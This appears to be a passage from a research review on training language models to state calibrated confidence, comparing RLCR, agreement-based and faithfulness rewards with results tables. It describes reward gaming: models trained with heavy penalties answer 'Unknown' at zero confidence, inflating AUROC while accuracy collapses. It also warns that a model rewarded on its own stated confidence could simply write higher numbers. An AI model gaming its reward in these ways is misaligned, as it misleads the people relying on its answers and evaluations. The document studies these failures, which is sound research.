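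Qwen2.5-3B learned to do exactly that on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table gives its accuracy in percent by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR's formula | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| RLCR's formula, squared error doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The doubled penalty also reduced the model's accuracy to zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but did almost no harm on an easier set. Logarithmic penalties caused similar failures unless they had a small weight.

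This kind of failure can raise AUROC. With the doubled penalty, Google's small Gemma 4 model answered 29.8% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 41.9% under RLCR's formula. Its AUROC was higher, at 0.90 instead of 0.73, because an "Unknown" with zero confidence is a wrong answer that is easy to rank below the correct ones. A higher AUROC after training therefore means little unless the model still attempts the same questions.

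RLCR's formula may also discourage guessing, though more mildly. After training with it, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 25% of the hardest questions, about as many as before training, whereas training on correctness cut that share to 6%. The likely reason is the p² in the expected reward. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an expected reward of 0.10 under a correctness reward but only 0.01 under RLCR. Halving the weight of the squared error would raise that to 0.055 and still favour honestly stated confidence. Tan and colleagues tested only the full and doubled weights.

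Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to these incentives. In several, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence settled near 0.1 for hundreds of updates while its accuracy rose. In one example, the model wrote that a source directly supported its answer, then gave its confidence as "10", apparently treating a scale of 0 to 100 as 0 to 10. Confidence also settled at this low level with the correctness reward, which ignores confidence, so the formula can't be the whole cause. Tan and colleagues repeated these runs and left the failed ones out of their main results. Two Llama models learned at first and then lost most of their accuracy under every formula tried. The researchers attribute this to the training algorithm and perhaps to tight limits on output length.

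### A number, a marker or a shared meaning

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) reward a right answer with 2q − q² and a wrong one with −q², where q is the stated confidence. This is RLCR's formula expanded, so their April 2026 results are a useful second test of it. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, clearly below the 0.230 that the model would get by stating 35.8% confidence in every answer.

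They also trained a model to write a warning marker in the middle of its reasoning instead of a number at the end. A right answer earns 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is below 57%. Average accuracy on six question sets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses that ended with a properly formatted answer rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Dividing accuracy by this share gives about 30% before training and 29% after, so better formatting could explain the whole gain in accuracy. The marker did become more informative, appearing in 59% of wrong responses after training, up from 38%.

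A model's stated confidence can also differ between responses that give the same answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) found this in a Llama model trained with RLCR and proposed training the model's agreement with itself instead. For each question, the model produces eight responses, and a judge decides which ones mean the same thing. A right response receives a reward equal to the share of the other responses that agree with it, and a wrong response receives a reward equal to the share that disagree. The method adds this reward to an ordinary correctness reward, with a weight that grows during training.

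Suppose four responses are right, three share one wrong answer and the last has a different wrong answer. The agreement part is 3/7 for each right response, 5/7 for each of the three and 1 for the last. On its own, it would reward the wrong responses more than the right ones, so the correctness reward is also needed. With equal weights, the totals are 1.43 for each right response, 0.71 for each of the three and 1.00 for the last. Unlike a majority-vote reward, this one uses labels to discourage agreement on wrong answers.

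Averaged over four question sets, Yu and colleagues found:

| Model | AUROC, agreement before training | AUROC, stated confidence after RLCR | AUROC, agreement after their training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.747 | 0.702 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.788 | 0.703 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.805 |

Even before training, agreement among a model's responses ranked questions better than its stated confidence did after training, although measuring agreement requires eight responses per question. But all eight responses get the same agreement score, so a model trained on that score with GRPO would learn nothing.

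### Confidence that matches the model's own behaviour

A model can describe its uncertainty accurately and still be wrong. If it gives the same false answer in all of 20 samples, its internal confidence, measured by agreement, is 100%, so stating 100% is faithful to its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), aims for this faithfulness, whereas RLCR trains confidence to match the rate of right answers.

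Their prompt asks for a confidence score after every sentence and divides the scale into five bands, from "very low certainty" to "very high certainty". The main reward depends on how closely the scores match the agreement among 32 sampled responses. The model also predicts how faithful its own scores are, and training uses the accuracy of that prediction. With F for the true share of sentences whose score is within 0.10 of the measured agreement, and F̂ for the model's prediction,

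Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)².

If a response is more faithful than its group's average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose that part is 0.2 for each of two responses, and both have a true share of 0.8. It rises to 0.40 for a response with a prediction of 0.8, and to 0.35 for one with a prediction of 0.3.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions about people, places and works, and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1. The Brier score here compares internal confidence with correctness, and lower is better.

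| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| | ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| | with self-judgements | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| | ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| | with self-judgements | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

For Llama, using the self-judgements made stated confidence more faithful but made internal confidence a worse guide to correctness. Training can therefore improve faithfulness while weakening the link between confidence and correctness, which a reward for quality needs.

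The self-judgements may also contribute less to the benefit than the method's name suggests. A prediction that is off by 0.5 still multiplies the advantage by 1.75, compared with 2 for a perfect one. Nearly every response of above-average faithfulness therefore gets a much larger advantage, however well the model judged itself. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning does not separate the effect of this larger advantage from the effect of accurate self-judgement.

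Liu and colleagues argue that their method avoids the late decline seen with other intrinsic rewards. But their total reward also included correctness and factual calibration, which both depend on known answers, and those answers could have kept the training stable.

### What self-training does to confidence without labels

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B without labels. They had it answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on all its answers, right or wrong, and repeated the process for five rounds. They then measured its token confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions.

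Accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, as did AUROC, from 0.711 to 0.704. The level of confidence changed more. After a correction that made the starting model's average confidence match its accuracy, the final model was overconfident by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers also fell, from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Training on one's own output does not have to cause this. If a model trains once on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected update is zero, because

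Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Training on an answer makes the model more likely to give it again, but these effects cancel out when each answer appears as often as its probability implies. The standard loop prevents this by discarding improbable tokens during sampling and training on each answer twice. In a single run that did neither, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat.

Selecting answers by confidence can also make a model overconfident. In another single run, Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers in each round, and the model ended up overconfident by 4.6 points. Training on a random half left it underconfident by 0.3 points. Selecting the confident half was no worse than the standard loop, which used all the answers and left the model overconfident by 4.9 points. Because each question had only one answer, the filter mostly selected questions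 the model found easy, so the run is a weak test of choosing between answers to the same question.

The model's level of confidence was easily corrected without new labels by rescaling its probabilities until their average entropy matched that of the calibrated starting model. This worked nearly as well as refitting on known answers, though calibrating the starting model had required labels. Such rescaling would do little for a GRPO reward.

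### Trained confidence as a reward on new tasks

RLCR's confidence remains partly reliable on unfamiliar tasks. After training on HotpotQA, its calibration error was seven times as high on other question sets, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, barely fell, from 0.69 to 0.68. That ability is more useful to keep than calibration, though these AUROC values come from comparing answers to different questions.

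Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and picked the one with the highest stated confidence. Accuracy, averaged over HotpotQA and the six unfamiliar sets, rose with the number of samples, so the trained confidence must carry some information about which answer to a question is right. Using the confidence to weight a majority vote worked better than picking the most confident answer.

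None of these studies used trained confidence as the reward on tasks without an answer key, and confidence that helps select answers may not work as a training reward. RLCR can penalise an unjustified 100% only because the program can check the response against the right answer. If the stated number became the reward, the model could increase its reward by writing higher numbers. The inconsistency that Yu and colleagues found would supply the initial differences for training to reinforce. If two responses gave the same answer but one stated a confidence of 0.6 and the other 0.9, GRPO would reinforce the second, which would teach the model only to state a higher number.

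A frozen copy of the trained model could rate the answers instead, so that the model in training no longer scores itself. But fixed judges have accepted more and more wrong answers as other models trained against them. RLCR teaches a model about the mistakes it happens to make, while training against the copy would select for mistakes that the copy rates highly. Mixing labelled tasks into every batch would keep penalising unjustified confidence, although a model might learn to report its confidence honestly only on tasks that resemble the labelled ones.

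Researchers could test all three arrangements by hiding the answers to part of a labelled dataset during training. They could then use those answers to check whether the trained confidence has above-chance within-prompt concordance on those tasks at the start, and for how many updates it stays above chance once that confidence is used as the reward.
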